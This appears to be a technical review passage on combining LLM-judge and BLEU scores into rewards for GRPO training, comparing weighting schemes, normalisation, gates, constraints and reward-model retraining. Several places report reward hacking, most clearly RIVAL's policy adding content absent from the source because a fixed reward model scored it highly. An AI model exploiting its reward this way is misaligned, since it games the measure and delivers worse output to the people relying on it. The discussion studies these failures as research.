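To check the weights, Cho and colleagues used 1,000 answers that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.5 for chance. They then tried other weights that added up to 1. Moving the judge's weight by 0.2 in either direction changed the AUC by less than 0.5%. Putting more weight on the fuzzy match soon lowered the AUC, and putting more on BLEU-1 lowered it steadily, to a minimum with BLEU-1 alone.

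The insensitivity to the judge's weight is mostly arithmetic, if the other two weights keep their ratio of three to one. Let w be the judge's weight and s the weighted average of the two overlap scores:

$$r = w \cdot \text{judge} + (1-w) \cdot s, \qquad s = 0.75 \cdot \text{fuzzy match} + 0.25 \cdot \text{BLEU-1}$$

As the previous section showed for binary judges, every pass ranks above every fail when w is above one half. Only s determines the order among answers with the same verdict. Every w between one half and 1 therefore produces the same ranking, and the same AUC, because the AUC depends only on the ranking.

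Cho and colleagues describe a range of judge weights from 0.4 to 0.8. Above 0.5, an answer that passed always outscores one that failed, so results had to be flat across three quarters of that range. Even at 0.4, a failed answer outscores one that passed only if its BLEU score is more than 0.67 higher, which is probably rare.

The judge also largely determines the AUC. Suppose it passes 95% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. It then gives the same verdict to both answers in only 9.5% of pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect answer. When w is above one half, the overlap scores can affect the ranking only in these tied pairs. Counting ties as half, the judge alone has an AUC of 0.95. If the overlap scores rank the correct answer first in three quarters of the ties, the AUC rises to 0.974, about the level that Cho and colleagues measured.

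The components with smaller weights can easily end up having no effect. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scores with the same weights to decide whether an answer counts as a hallucination, with a cut-off at 0.5. A positive verdict from the judge contributes 0.6 and the other two scores together contribute at most 0.4, so the labels for all 369,837 questions in the study would be the same without the fuzzy match and BLEU-1.

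The weights also predate the larger test. An earlier version of the paper, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025), described them as "manual" and checked them on 100 labeled answers. The 2026 version has ten times as many labels but uses the same weights. Testing against the labels confirmed that the weights were a reasonable guess, which is about as much as this kind of test can do.

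Cho and colleagues argue for including the overlap scores mainly because they help the bandit learn. With the judge alone, nearly all rewards fall on two values, which they argue makes it harder for the bandit to balance trying new options against repeating successful ones. The overlap scores give partial credit to answers worded almost like the correct one, but such answers can be completely wrong. In one of their examples, the correct count of integers is 9 and GPT-4o first answered 8. Two answers that differ only in that digit could have nearly the same overlap score, so the wrong one might earn almost 0.4. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 would also give graded rewards, without this problem.

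The bandit's results can't test the weights either. Its best version earned a higher reward than the unrewritten question in 87.5% of cases, but that reward is calculated with the same weights.

### Why a good ranking does not fix the training weight

GRPO uses the sizes of the rewards, so two weights with the same AUC can train a policy differently. The following invented group has two correct and two incorrect outputs, a binary judge that is right about all four, and an overlap score s:

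| Output | Judge | Overlap | Advantage, w = 0.51 | Advantage, w = 0.6 | Advantage, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, worded like the reference | 1 | 0.9 | +1.43 | +1.36 | +1.08 |
| Correct paraphrase | 1 | 0.1 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.91 |
| Wrong, worded like the reference | 0 | 0.8 | −0.30 | −0.49 | −0.92 |
| Wrong, worded differently | 0 | 0.1 | −1.35 | −1.31 | −1.07 |

The AUC is 1 at all three weights, but the paraphrase's advantage is four times as large at a weight of 0.9 as at 0.51. At 0.51, training mostly teaches the policy to write like the reference.

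Another test before training was similarly inconclusive. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) combined COMETKiwi with LaBSE, an embedding model that compares the translation with the source. Neither neural score uses a reference. For each of 13 languages, they took 50 sentences with six translations of graded quality and measured how well the reward correlated with the quality ranks under five weightings. The average correlation was between 0.90 and 0.94 in absolute value for all five, so they chose equal weights.

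Six translations that range from good to bad are much easier to rank than eight outputs of one policy. The averages also hid a difference between languages. For Yoruba, the correlation was 0.94 with LaBSE alone but only 0.81 with COMETKiwi alone, so a developer should run the test separately for each language or type of prompt. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found only small gains in Arabic and Belarusian after training, even though the reward had ranked translations in those languages well. They concluded that good ranking is necessary but not sufficient for a large improvement.

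The test becomes more sensitive if people label only pairs that can distinguish the candidate weights. Suppose a developer is deciding between a share of 0.1 and 0.3 for BLEU. The two weights rank a pair differently only if the share at which BLEU overturns the judge's preference lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The developer can compute judge and BLEU scores for thousands of unlabeled pairs from the starting policy, and annotators then need to label only about 100 of the pairs that the two weights rank differently. If annotators agree with the smaller weight on 60 of 100 pairs, the result is two standard errors from an even split.

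### Designing the short runs

A fair comparison changes only the weights. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which trains a system to write reports on rare diseases, is a useful example, although its default reward has no LLM judge. The reward is a weighted sum of six scores between 0 and 1. The researchers repeated GRPO with several sets of weights, keeping the starting SFT checkpoint, data, training budget, sampling settings and evaluation the same. To test the score for identifying the source article, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. The average result fell from 71.7 to 69.8.

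For a judge and BLEU, five settings are a reasonable minimum: the judge alone, BLEU alone and three mixtures. The mixtures should be spaced by effective weight, for example with BLEU accounting for 10%, 25% and 50% of the reward differences within a group, because equal steps in the nominal weight can leave the same score dominating all three. A developer needs the judge-only run to tell whether BLEU contributes anything, and the BLEU-only run to tell whether the judge is worth its cost.

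Every setting also needs at least two runs with different random seeds. If the final score varies by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five equally good settings, each run once, will beat their average by about 0.6 points. A developer could easily mistake that gap for evidence that one setting is better.

*Clinically Structured Surrogate Rewards for Post-SFT Medical Image Captioning* (2026) uses a reward with four components, including one for wording and one for meaning. The researchers removed each component in turn. The overall score was 0.3778 with all four, 0.3770 without the meaning component and 0.3736 without the wording component. Each setting had only one training run, so these differences don't establish that wording matters more than meaning, and the researchers rightly decline to rank the combinations.

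The same study compares SFT with the trained model using confidence intervals from a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the per-example differences between two models. A developer should also calculate these intervals when comparing weights. They account for variation due to the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs, so they don't replace repeated training.

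Testing several weights takes a manageable amount of compute for smaller models. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained translation models of up to 7 billion parameters on four GPUs in about 13 hours each. At that rate, five weight settings with two runs each would take about 520 GPU-hours, not counting a prompted judge.

A weight that does well in a short run can fail in a longer one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with judges that did not reason, independent scores first rose and then collapsed. A run that stopped during the rise would make such a judge look excellent. The developer should therefore do full-length runs with the best two settings before choosing one, and keep the intermediate checkpoints.

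### BLEU weights in literary translation

The most informative published comparison is by Lin and colleagues, whose reward adds BLEU to a trained reward model's score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT, then ran GRPO from that checkpoint with five settings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored translations of 2,000 test passages in three ways: without a reference, on a 5-point scale, and on a 100-point scale. The 100-point score was the main one.

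| Reward | Main score | Reference-free score | 5-point score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 65.74 | 72.66 | 3.54 |
| Reward model alone | 64.48 | 69.71 | 3.50 |
| Reward model plus 0.01 × BLEU | 66.10 | 71.86 | 3.58 |
| Reward model plus 0.05 × BLEU | 67.25 | 73.11 | 3.60 |
| Reward model plus 0.1 × BLEU | 66.80 | 73.40 | 3.59 |
| BLEU alone (coefficient 1) | 65.49 | 72.75 | 3.53 |

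All three mixtures improved on the checkpoint's main score, but neither signal alone did. The reward model alone made the policy worse on all three measures, and BLEU alone did better than the reward model on each. The mixture with the smallest coefficient did not beat the checkpoint on the reference-free score. Lin and colleagues take the lower main score at a coefficient of 0.1 as a sign of too much reliance on matching words. But the reference-free score was still rising at that point, so the best coefficient depends on which score the developer trusts.

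Reward hacking is a likely reason for the reward model's failure, since a policy trained on it alone could exploit its errors. The preference data may also be part of the problem. Lin and colleagues tried three methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), that train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. All three produced main scores between 62.6 and 63.7, even further below the checkpoint's.

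BLEU probably helped by keeping the policy close to the references. Training on BLEU alone could add little, because SFT had already trained the model on the same references for three epochs.

The penalty for invalid formatting was also much weaker in the BLEU-only run than in the others. It equals 5 BLEU points at that run's coefficient of 1, compared with 100 at a coefficient of 0.05. The effect may have been small, since an output without a readable translation would probably lose its BLEU score as well.

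The coefficients don't measure how much influence BLEU had. In the invented group from the previous section, coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 give BLEU effective weights of 15%, 47% and 64%. If the real groups were similar, the best setting gave BLEU about half the influence.

The exact optimum is uncertain because Lin and colleagues report only one training result per setting. They evaluated the best model three times, and it scored 67.25, 67.25 and 67.23, but this only shows that Claude's scoring is stable. If all five settings were equally good, the three mixtures would still take the top three places by chance one time in ten. The 2.77-point gap between the reward model alone and the best mixture is more convincing than the 0.45-point gap between coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1.

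The sweep also appears to use the same test passages as the main results. If the researchers chose the weight from these scores, the 67.25 is slightly inflated. Choosing the weight on separate passages would have avoided this.

No people rated the translations in the sweep. Lin and colleagues considered human evaluation too expensive because it requires readers who know both languages and literature. Other LLM judges scored the finished model, but not the versions with different weights.

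Finally, the references and the preference pairs came from the same process. A large Qwen model translated each passage, revised it once for fluency and once for literary effect, merged the revisions and scored the result, for up to eight rounds. The highest-scoring version became the reference, and versions with different scores became preference pairs. BLEU and the reward model therefore both reflect the Qwen model's judgments, so its mistakes could enter both scores without either score correcting the other.

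The quality of these references probably mattered a lot. SFT on the dataset's original references gave a main score of 57.09, compared with 65.74 for the new ones. If BLEU had been computed against the original references, the best weight for it might have been much smaller, or zero.

### Choosing a measure outside the reward

A policy trained on a score usually improves on that score, so a fair comparison needs a different one. Feng and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of evaluation score affects the conclusion. They trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate between English and Chinese, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. The reward was BLEU, COMETKiwi or their equally weighted sum, all on a 0–1 scale. COMETKiwi is a translation quality metric, not a prompted LLM judge. Every run used the same bonus for correct formatting.

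For English to Chinese, the 7B models scored as follows:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Feng and colleagues average the three columns, and by this measure the mixed reward wins clearly, with 62.3 compared with 58.3 for BLEU and 58.2 for COMETKiwi. But two of the three columns are rewards that the mixed policy trained on. Only XCOMET, a neural metric that also uses a reference, was outside all the rewards. Here are its scores for both model sizes and both directions:

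| Model and direction | Before training | BLEU | COMETKiwi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English to Chinese | 69.8 | 70.2 | 79.4 | 76.4 |
| 7B, Chinese to English | 85.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| 3B, English to Chinese | 67.1 | 65.7 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| 3B, Chinese to English | 76.8 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 84.1 |

Adding COMETKiwi to BLEU helped in all four cases. Adding BLEU to COMETKiwi lowered the XCOMET score by 1.9 to 4.8 points in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. However, XCOMET may favor the policy trained on COMETKiwi alone, because the two metrics belong to the same family and may miss the same errors. That policy's BLEU score for English to Chinese fell from 31.1 to 23.1, which could reflect freer wording, a loss of accuracy or both, and human evaluation could have distinguished between these explanations.

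The mixed reward also produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone in all four cases, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. COMETKiwi may have moved the policy towards better translations that were also closer to the reference. As with Lin and colleagues' mixtures, adding the second score did not just improve one kind of quality at the expense of another.

On three language pairs that the models had not trained on, the average XCOMET score was 82.4 with COMETKiwi as the reward, 76.6 with BLEU and 82.0 with both. The model trained with both has an XCOMET score of exactly 88.69 for German to English and for German to Chinese, and another table in the paper also gives it identical COMETKiwi scores for these two pairs. The scores for one pair were probably copied from the other by mistake, so the difference between 82.4 and 82.0 means little.

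In *Beyond N-grams* (2025), a study of medical report generation, a reward combining token-level, concept-level and semantic-level components did best on three datasets, and each level was also useful alone. However, the evaluation includes BLEU and other overlap scores, which a token-level reward is likely to raise. The result supports mixing several scores but doesn't show how much weight the overlap component should get when the goal is a correct report.

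### A case where BLEU made the mixture worse

The clearest negative result is for translation between Tibetan and Chinese. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with brief supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 sentence pairs, then with GRPO on about 90,000 more. The main reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the output and the reference. A rule-based check added a fixed amount if the output did not mix languages.

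| Reward | Similarity after training |
|---|---|
| None (after brief SFT) | 0.5593 |
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.7164 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.6175 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.2312 |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that BLEU restricts the policy to the reference's wording and so prevents it from exploring other ways to express the meaning. This is plausible, but the comparison favors the embedding reward. They name only the embedding model that supplied the reward, and they do not say what computed the similarity in the evaluation. If the same model did both, the best policy was the one trained only on the measure used to test it. They report no LLM judgments or human ratings for this comparison, although they used GPT-5.2 as a judge elsewhere in the study.

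Adding the embedding similarity to BLEU unexpectedly lowered the similarity from 0.6375 to 0.6175. Training on a score usually raises it, so a conflict between wording and meaning can't explain this result. The drop may be due to chance, or the extra component may have weakened the language check, because a third score can reduce the influence of the other two. The check was important. Without it, the similarity fell to 0.2312, and the researchers report that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. They give weights of 1.5 for similarity and 1 for the language check but none for BLEU, so readers can't calculate the check's share of the three-part reward.

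A fairer test would have included several BLEU weights and required outputs to pass the language check, instead of making the check one term in a sum. The result shows only that one unspecified mixture did badly on a measure that may have been part of its own reward.

When GPT-5.2 compared the best GRPO policy with a model that received SFT on all the data, it preferred the SFT model's translations in 59.2% of cases and the GRPO policy's in 33.5%. But GRPO better preserved the model's ability to answer questions about Chinese texts, with an average of 47.0 compared with 41.8 for SFT. A developer who compares only rewards would miss both differences. The short runs should therefore include SFT on the same references and a test of abilities that the training doesn't target.

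### Why the studies disagree

Looking at how the other score performed without BLEU helps reconcile the results. The next table adds Chang and colleagues' experiment with BLEU and a reward model, described earlier. It shows the best mixture from Lin and colleagues and the English-to-Chinese results for Feng and colleagues' 7B model.

| Study | Other score | Measure | Before GRPO | Other score alone | With BLEU added |
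|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model | Claude's rating | 65.74 | 64.48 | 67.25 |
| Feng and colleagues | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | 69.8 | 79.4 | 76.4 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Embedding similarity, with language check | Embedding similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.618 |
| Chang and colleagues | Reward model | Four instruction benchmarks | 34.3 | 44.1 | 43.9 |

BLEU helped in the one study where training on the other score alone made the policy worse than its starting point. In the remaining three, the other score already worked well, and adding BLEU made no clear difference or lowered the result. This fits the idea that BLEU mainly serves to keep the policy from exploiting a flawed score, and that it hinders training when the other score is reliable.

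Four studies are too few to establish this, and other differences could explain the pattern. Lin and colleagues had more chances to find a good mixture because they tried three, while the others tried one each. Their checkpoint had also already learned from the references for three epochs, so there was less left to gain and the reward model's flaws may have shown sooner. Feng and colleagues started from base models that had much more to learn. The results also depend on the measure, since Feng and colleagues' mixture looks worse than COMETKiwi alone when judged by COMETKiwi but far better when judged by BLEU.

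None of these four studies used a prompted judge in the reward, so the same weights may work differently with one. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on good and deliberately damaged answers to the same problem, so that it could distinguish the kinds of answers that GRPO compares. Lin and colleagues' preference pairs were also different translations of the same passage. A prompted judge without such training may produce more tied scores, which increase BLEU's influence. But BLEU might be less necessary if the judge is given the reference.

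The judge-only run is therefore the most useful of the short runs. If it improves on the checkpoint and no mixture beats it by more than the variation between repeated runs, the developer should leave BLEU out. If it falls below the checkpoint, a mixture may help, but the developer should first read the outputs to see what the judge is rewarding, since a better judge prompt might fix the problem. When several mixtures do equally well, the smallest BLEU weight is the safest choice, because a larger one lets BLEU overturn more of the judge's correct preferences.

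## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

A fixed weighted sum has some faults that no choice of weights can fix. The weights stay the same while the policy changes, a high score on one component can make up for a failure on another, and raising a score keeps increasing the reward even after further gains have stopped being useful. Researchers have tried several remedies, but mostly with rule-based checks or trained metrics, so the evidence for combining a prompted judge with BLEU is indirect.

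### Normalizing each score before adding

With an ordinary sum, GRPO can give an output the same advantage whether it beats the others on one score or on both. Suppose a group has two outputs, each graded on two pass/fail checks, and the first output fails both. If the second passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and 1 in either case.

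Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a method that keeps the two cases apart. It standardizes each score within its group, as in Ichihara and colleagues' method, adds the results with their weights, and then standardizes the sums across the whole batch:

$$A_i = w_J\,z(J_i) + w_B\,z(\text{BLEU}_i), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

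Here z is a score standardized within its group. In the example, with both weights set to 1, the sums A_i are −1 and 1 when the better output passes one check, and −2 and 2 when it passes both. Standardizing across the batch keeps the size of the advantages steady regardless of the number of scores. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

The batch step increases BLEU's effect in tied groups, where the judge gives every response the same score, if such groups are common. Suppose the judge has a weight of 0.8 and BLEU 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. When ties are rare, BLEU alone produces advantages of about 0.24 in a tied group. When 90% of groups are tied, the batch's standard deviation is smaller, and those advantages rise to about 0.62.

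Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to call the right software functions in a set format. Both rewards were rule-based. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
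| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% result suggests that dropping the division is risky while the scores are still on different scales. A likely explanation is that the division enlarges small format differences whenever all the outputs in a group are equally correct. This helped here because a format check is exact. Rescaling the two rewards first might have avoided the failure.

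On math problems, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer answers over the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but higher accuracy in only 10.

A later paper, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results with GDPO. On tool calling, GDPO did better than GRPO with a 1.5B model (33.8% against 32.6%) but worse with a 3B model (35.6% against 36.3%). On summarizing Reddit posts, with a prompted Gemini model scoring quality and conciseness, GDPO reached 18.8 out of 20 and GRPO 18.2.

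He et al. measured a 3 to 4% increase in time per training step with GDPO. The more serious problem for BLEU is that standardizing scores within each group enlarges chance differences between them.

### Changing the weights during training

A policy may learn one component of the reward long before another. He and colleagues argue that the learned component then contributes mostly noise, while its weight stays the same. Their method, SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), recalculates the weights for every batch from the coefficient of variation, which is a score's standard deviation divided by its mean:

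$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

SAW gives a small weight to a component whose scores are high and nearly uniform. With GRPO, it applies the weights to the raw scores before adding them, and with GDPO, it applies them to the standardized scores.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B (accuracy, %) | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
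| Tool calling, 3B (accuracy, %) | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, 1.5B (score out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

SAW improved every average and added less than 3% to the time per step. An alternative that calculates weights from each reward's gradients took more than twice as long as the baseline. But most of SAW's gains are under one point, and He and colleagues averaged over repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The same Gemini judge supplied both the reward and the final score for the summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the judge.

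With a judge and BLEU, SAW would give BLEU more weight as the judge passed more outputs. If BLEU has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across the batch, its weight is 33% when a binary judge passes half the outputs, 60% when it passes 90%, and 83% when it passes 99%. This shift would be useful if the policy had learned to get bad outputs past the judge. But SAW would make the same shift if the outputs really were good, which would push the policy towards the reference's wording for no benefit.

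The coefficient of variation has two other weaknesses. BLEU can vary widely across a batch just because some prompts have more predictable answers, even if it hardly varies within each group. Shifting a scale also changes the weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, judge ratings with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 0.25. Subtracting 1 from every rating raises it to 0.33. He et al. acknowledge both problems in general terms.

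Qian and colleagues instead set a target for each component. A component's weight rises in proportion to the gap when its average is below the target, and falls more slowly when its average is above. Smoothing and fixed limits prevent sudden changes. They report that this method did better than fixed weights when training a 14B judge model. For BLEU, a target would at least let the developer decide how much overlap is enough, whereas SAW responds only to the spread and the mean.

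### Gates and floors

A gate makes one score a condition for earning another, so a high score on one can't make up for a failure on the other. Lowering a weight doesn't reliably achieve this. In mathematics experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues, cutting the weight on answer length by a quarter or by half changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The policy still met the length limit because length was so much easier to learn than correctness.

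They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, a 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the overlong share from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect once the length reward depended on correctness.

With a judge and BLEU, the equivalent is to add BLEU only if the judge passes the output. Here are the four outputs from the aspirin example again, with a binary judge that is always right and equal weights:

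| Output | Judge | BLEU | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, BLEU only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 1 | 1.000 | +1.51 | +1.48 |
| B: Avoid aspirin ahead of the operation | 1 | 0.058 | +0.21 | +0.35 |
| A: The patient should take aspirin before surgery | 0 | 0.515 | −0.54 | −0.92 |
| Take aspirin with food | 0 | 0.059 | −1.17 | −0.92 |

Output A no longer receives any reward for resembling the reference, provided the judge rejects it. If the judge passes A, BLEU again ranks it above the correct paraphrase B.

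The gate can also work the other way, with a minimum BLEU score that an output must reach before the judge's score counts. Above this floor, BLEU has no influence, so it can't pull the policy towards copying. But the floor has to be low. In the aspirin example, a floor of 0.1 would reject B and admit A. This method suits longer texts better, because a good answer of several paragraphs will usually share some phrases with the reference. A developer can compute BLEU for a few hundred outputs that people have approved and set the floor below nearly all of their scores.

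For a specific fault, a direct check is better than a BLEU floor. Ichihara and colleagues' penalty for the wrong language, mentioned earlier, reduced non-Chinese outputs from 68.7% to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO. The strictest design, in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), uses only such checks. Its reward is the minimum of three pass/fail scores for format, length and diversity, so an output that fails any of them gets 0.

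The drawback of a gate is that all failing outputs get the same reward. If each output has a 10% chance of passing, all eight outputs fail in 43% of groups, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, saw this effect when training a 3B model to plan driving routes. Their benchmark score drops to zero if the car causes a collision or breaks certain other rules. Training directly on this score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes, while a version with softer constraints reached 0.774. The gate still did better than three of the four fixed weighted sums they tried; the four scored between 0.445 and 0.623.

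### Constraints

A constraint replaces BLEU's weight with a target. For example, a developer could maximize the judge's score while requiring an average BLEU of at least 0.25. The weight on BLEU, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, then changes after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(0.25 - \text{average BLEU})\big)$$

Here η controls how fast λ changes. λ grows when BLEU is below the target and shrinks, eventually to zero, when BLEU is above it. A constraint on the average is less strict than a gate, because a good paraphrase can have a BLEU near zero as long as other outputs keep the average at the target.

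Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues introduced this approach for composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with two rewards. One was METEOR, the word-matching score mentioned earlier. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the output had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

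They first trained policies on each reward alone. As the reward increased, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward value at the peak the "proxy point". The best values for the two rewards together (0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent) differed from those found separately, because the rewards were correlated.

The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at their proxy points. Its multipliers could become negative, which let it push a reward back down when the reward rose above its proxy point. Over five runs, it ended with a better evaluation score than a fixed weighted sum, although the researchers had spent ten runs tuning the sum's weights. It also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Moving the proxy points 10% up or down made the results worse.

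The evaluation score averaged BLEU and similar overlap scores with measures of vocabulary variety, and did not include human judgments. The researchers chose it because it showed the rise and fall they wanted to study. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold rewards at a chosen level, but not that people would prefer the resulting text.

Finding the targets also took ten runs. Searching for them within a single run, twice as long, gave good results too, but still required regular access to the evaluation score. For a judge and BLEU, that would mean collecting human ratings or paying for a stronger judge during training.

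Later work mostly concerns how the multipliers behave. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with an LLM-based reward model. It found that the multipliers reacted too slowly under the function Moskovitz and colleagues used to limit them, and replaced that function with a simple cut-off. Moskovitz and colleagues had also noted that theory guarantees convergence only for the average over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies convergence of the final policy.

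GRPO creates a further difficulty. If the multiplier enters the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, raising it also changes the divisor, and with it the influence of every other score. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardize each score first and apply the multipliers afterwards. They tested this on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers subject to constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The table shows the share of correct answers:

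| Qwen2.5 model | GDPO | Multipliers before standardizing | Multipliers after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3B | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The 7B model's answers were about twice as long with the constraint on correctness as with GDPO (257 tokens compared with 127). This tradeoff is intended when correctness matters more than brevity.

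*Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes a case in which the multiplier has no effect. For some prompts in its safety training, rewards within a group differ only because of the constrained score. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the multiplier, just as it cancels BLEU's coefficient when the judge's scores are tied. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead doesn't solve this, because a larger multiplier then mainly weakens the advantages on other prompts. A developer who constrains BLEU should check that raising the multiplier changes the advantages.

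### RIVAL: retraining the scorer

In all these methods, the scorers stay the same while the policy changes. *RIVAL* shows how badly a fixed reward model can fail as a result, and is one of the few projects to use BLEU in the solution. The project aimed to translate informal Chinese video subtitles into English. GPT-4o wrote the strong translations, and the starting policy, a 7B Qwen model, wrote the weak ones. A 72B reward model learned to score the strong translations higher, and it ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly.

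GRPO training on this reward model produced worse translations than SFT on the same source texts. The policy learned to add content that wasn't in the source, which the reward model scored highly. The reward rose throughout training, but the gap between the policy's translations and the strong translations narrowed at first and then widened, as measured by GPT-4o prompted as a judge.

The 99.5% accuracy was misleading because the pairs were uniform. The reward model had learned only to tell GPT-4o's translations from the starting policy's, and training soon produced translations unlike either. Training also used no KL penalty.

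*RIVAL* therefore alternates between the two models:

1. The current policy translates the source texts, and the researchers discard translations that are already very similar to the strong ones.
2. The reward model trains to score the strong translations above the policy's new ones, along with some from earlier rounds.
3. The policy trains with GRPO on the updated reward model, and the cycle starts again.

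On subtitles, the researchers used only this preference signal. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4, and COMETKiwi scored them separately.

| Subtitles, Chinese to English | GPT-4o rating | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| SFT | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The second round clearly beat SFT. In the third round, GPT-4o's rating fell, although COMETKiwi rose slightly. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the policy was learning to match, so its ratings may favor the method, though three outside annotators gave similar scores. On Chinese-to-German medical texts, which were not in the training data, the rating went from 2.94 to 2.93 after three rounds, while SFT lowered it to 2.81.

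The researchers took the fall in the third round as a sign that the preference signal alone was unstable. They added a second output to the reward model, which learned to predict BLEU from the source and the translation. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BLEU}}, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

This α balances the reward model's two training objectives and is not BLEU's weight in the policy's reward. The paper doesn't say how it combines the two outputs into that reward.

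The researchers preferred predicted BLEU to the real score because references can contain errors, which a model trained on many references should smooth out. But predicted BLEU loses much of BLEU's appeal because it is no longer a fixed formula, so a policy could learn to exploit it. The prediction's average error was 0.19, apparently on the 0–1 scale, which is larger than many BLEU differences within a group. Every strong translation also had a training target of 1, the perfect score, because it served as its own reference. The model's second output was therefore trained partly on the same distinction as the first.

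The researchers tested the combination on different data, formal Chinese–English texts from the WMT translation competitions. They also measured English–German translation, which the training did not cover. Each cell shows BLEU, then COMETKiwi:

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | English to German (not trained) | German to English (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.5 / 65.4 | 25.6 / 68.6 | 27.2 / 71.5 | 36.9 / 74.2 |
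| SFT | 38.8 / 71.4 | 32.2 / 71.9 | 22.2 / 67.9 | 34.7 / 71.2 |
| First round | 34.8 / 69.1 | 29.5 / 70.2 | 26.4 / 71.5 | 35.4 / 73.5 |
| Second round | 38.6 / 69.7 | 32.9 / 72.4 | 25.7 / 69.9 | 35.3 / 72.7 |
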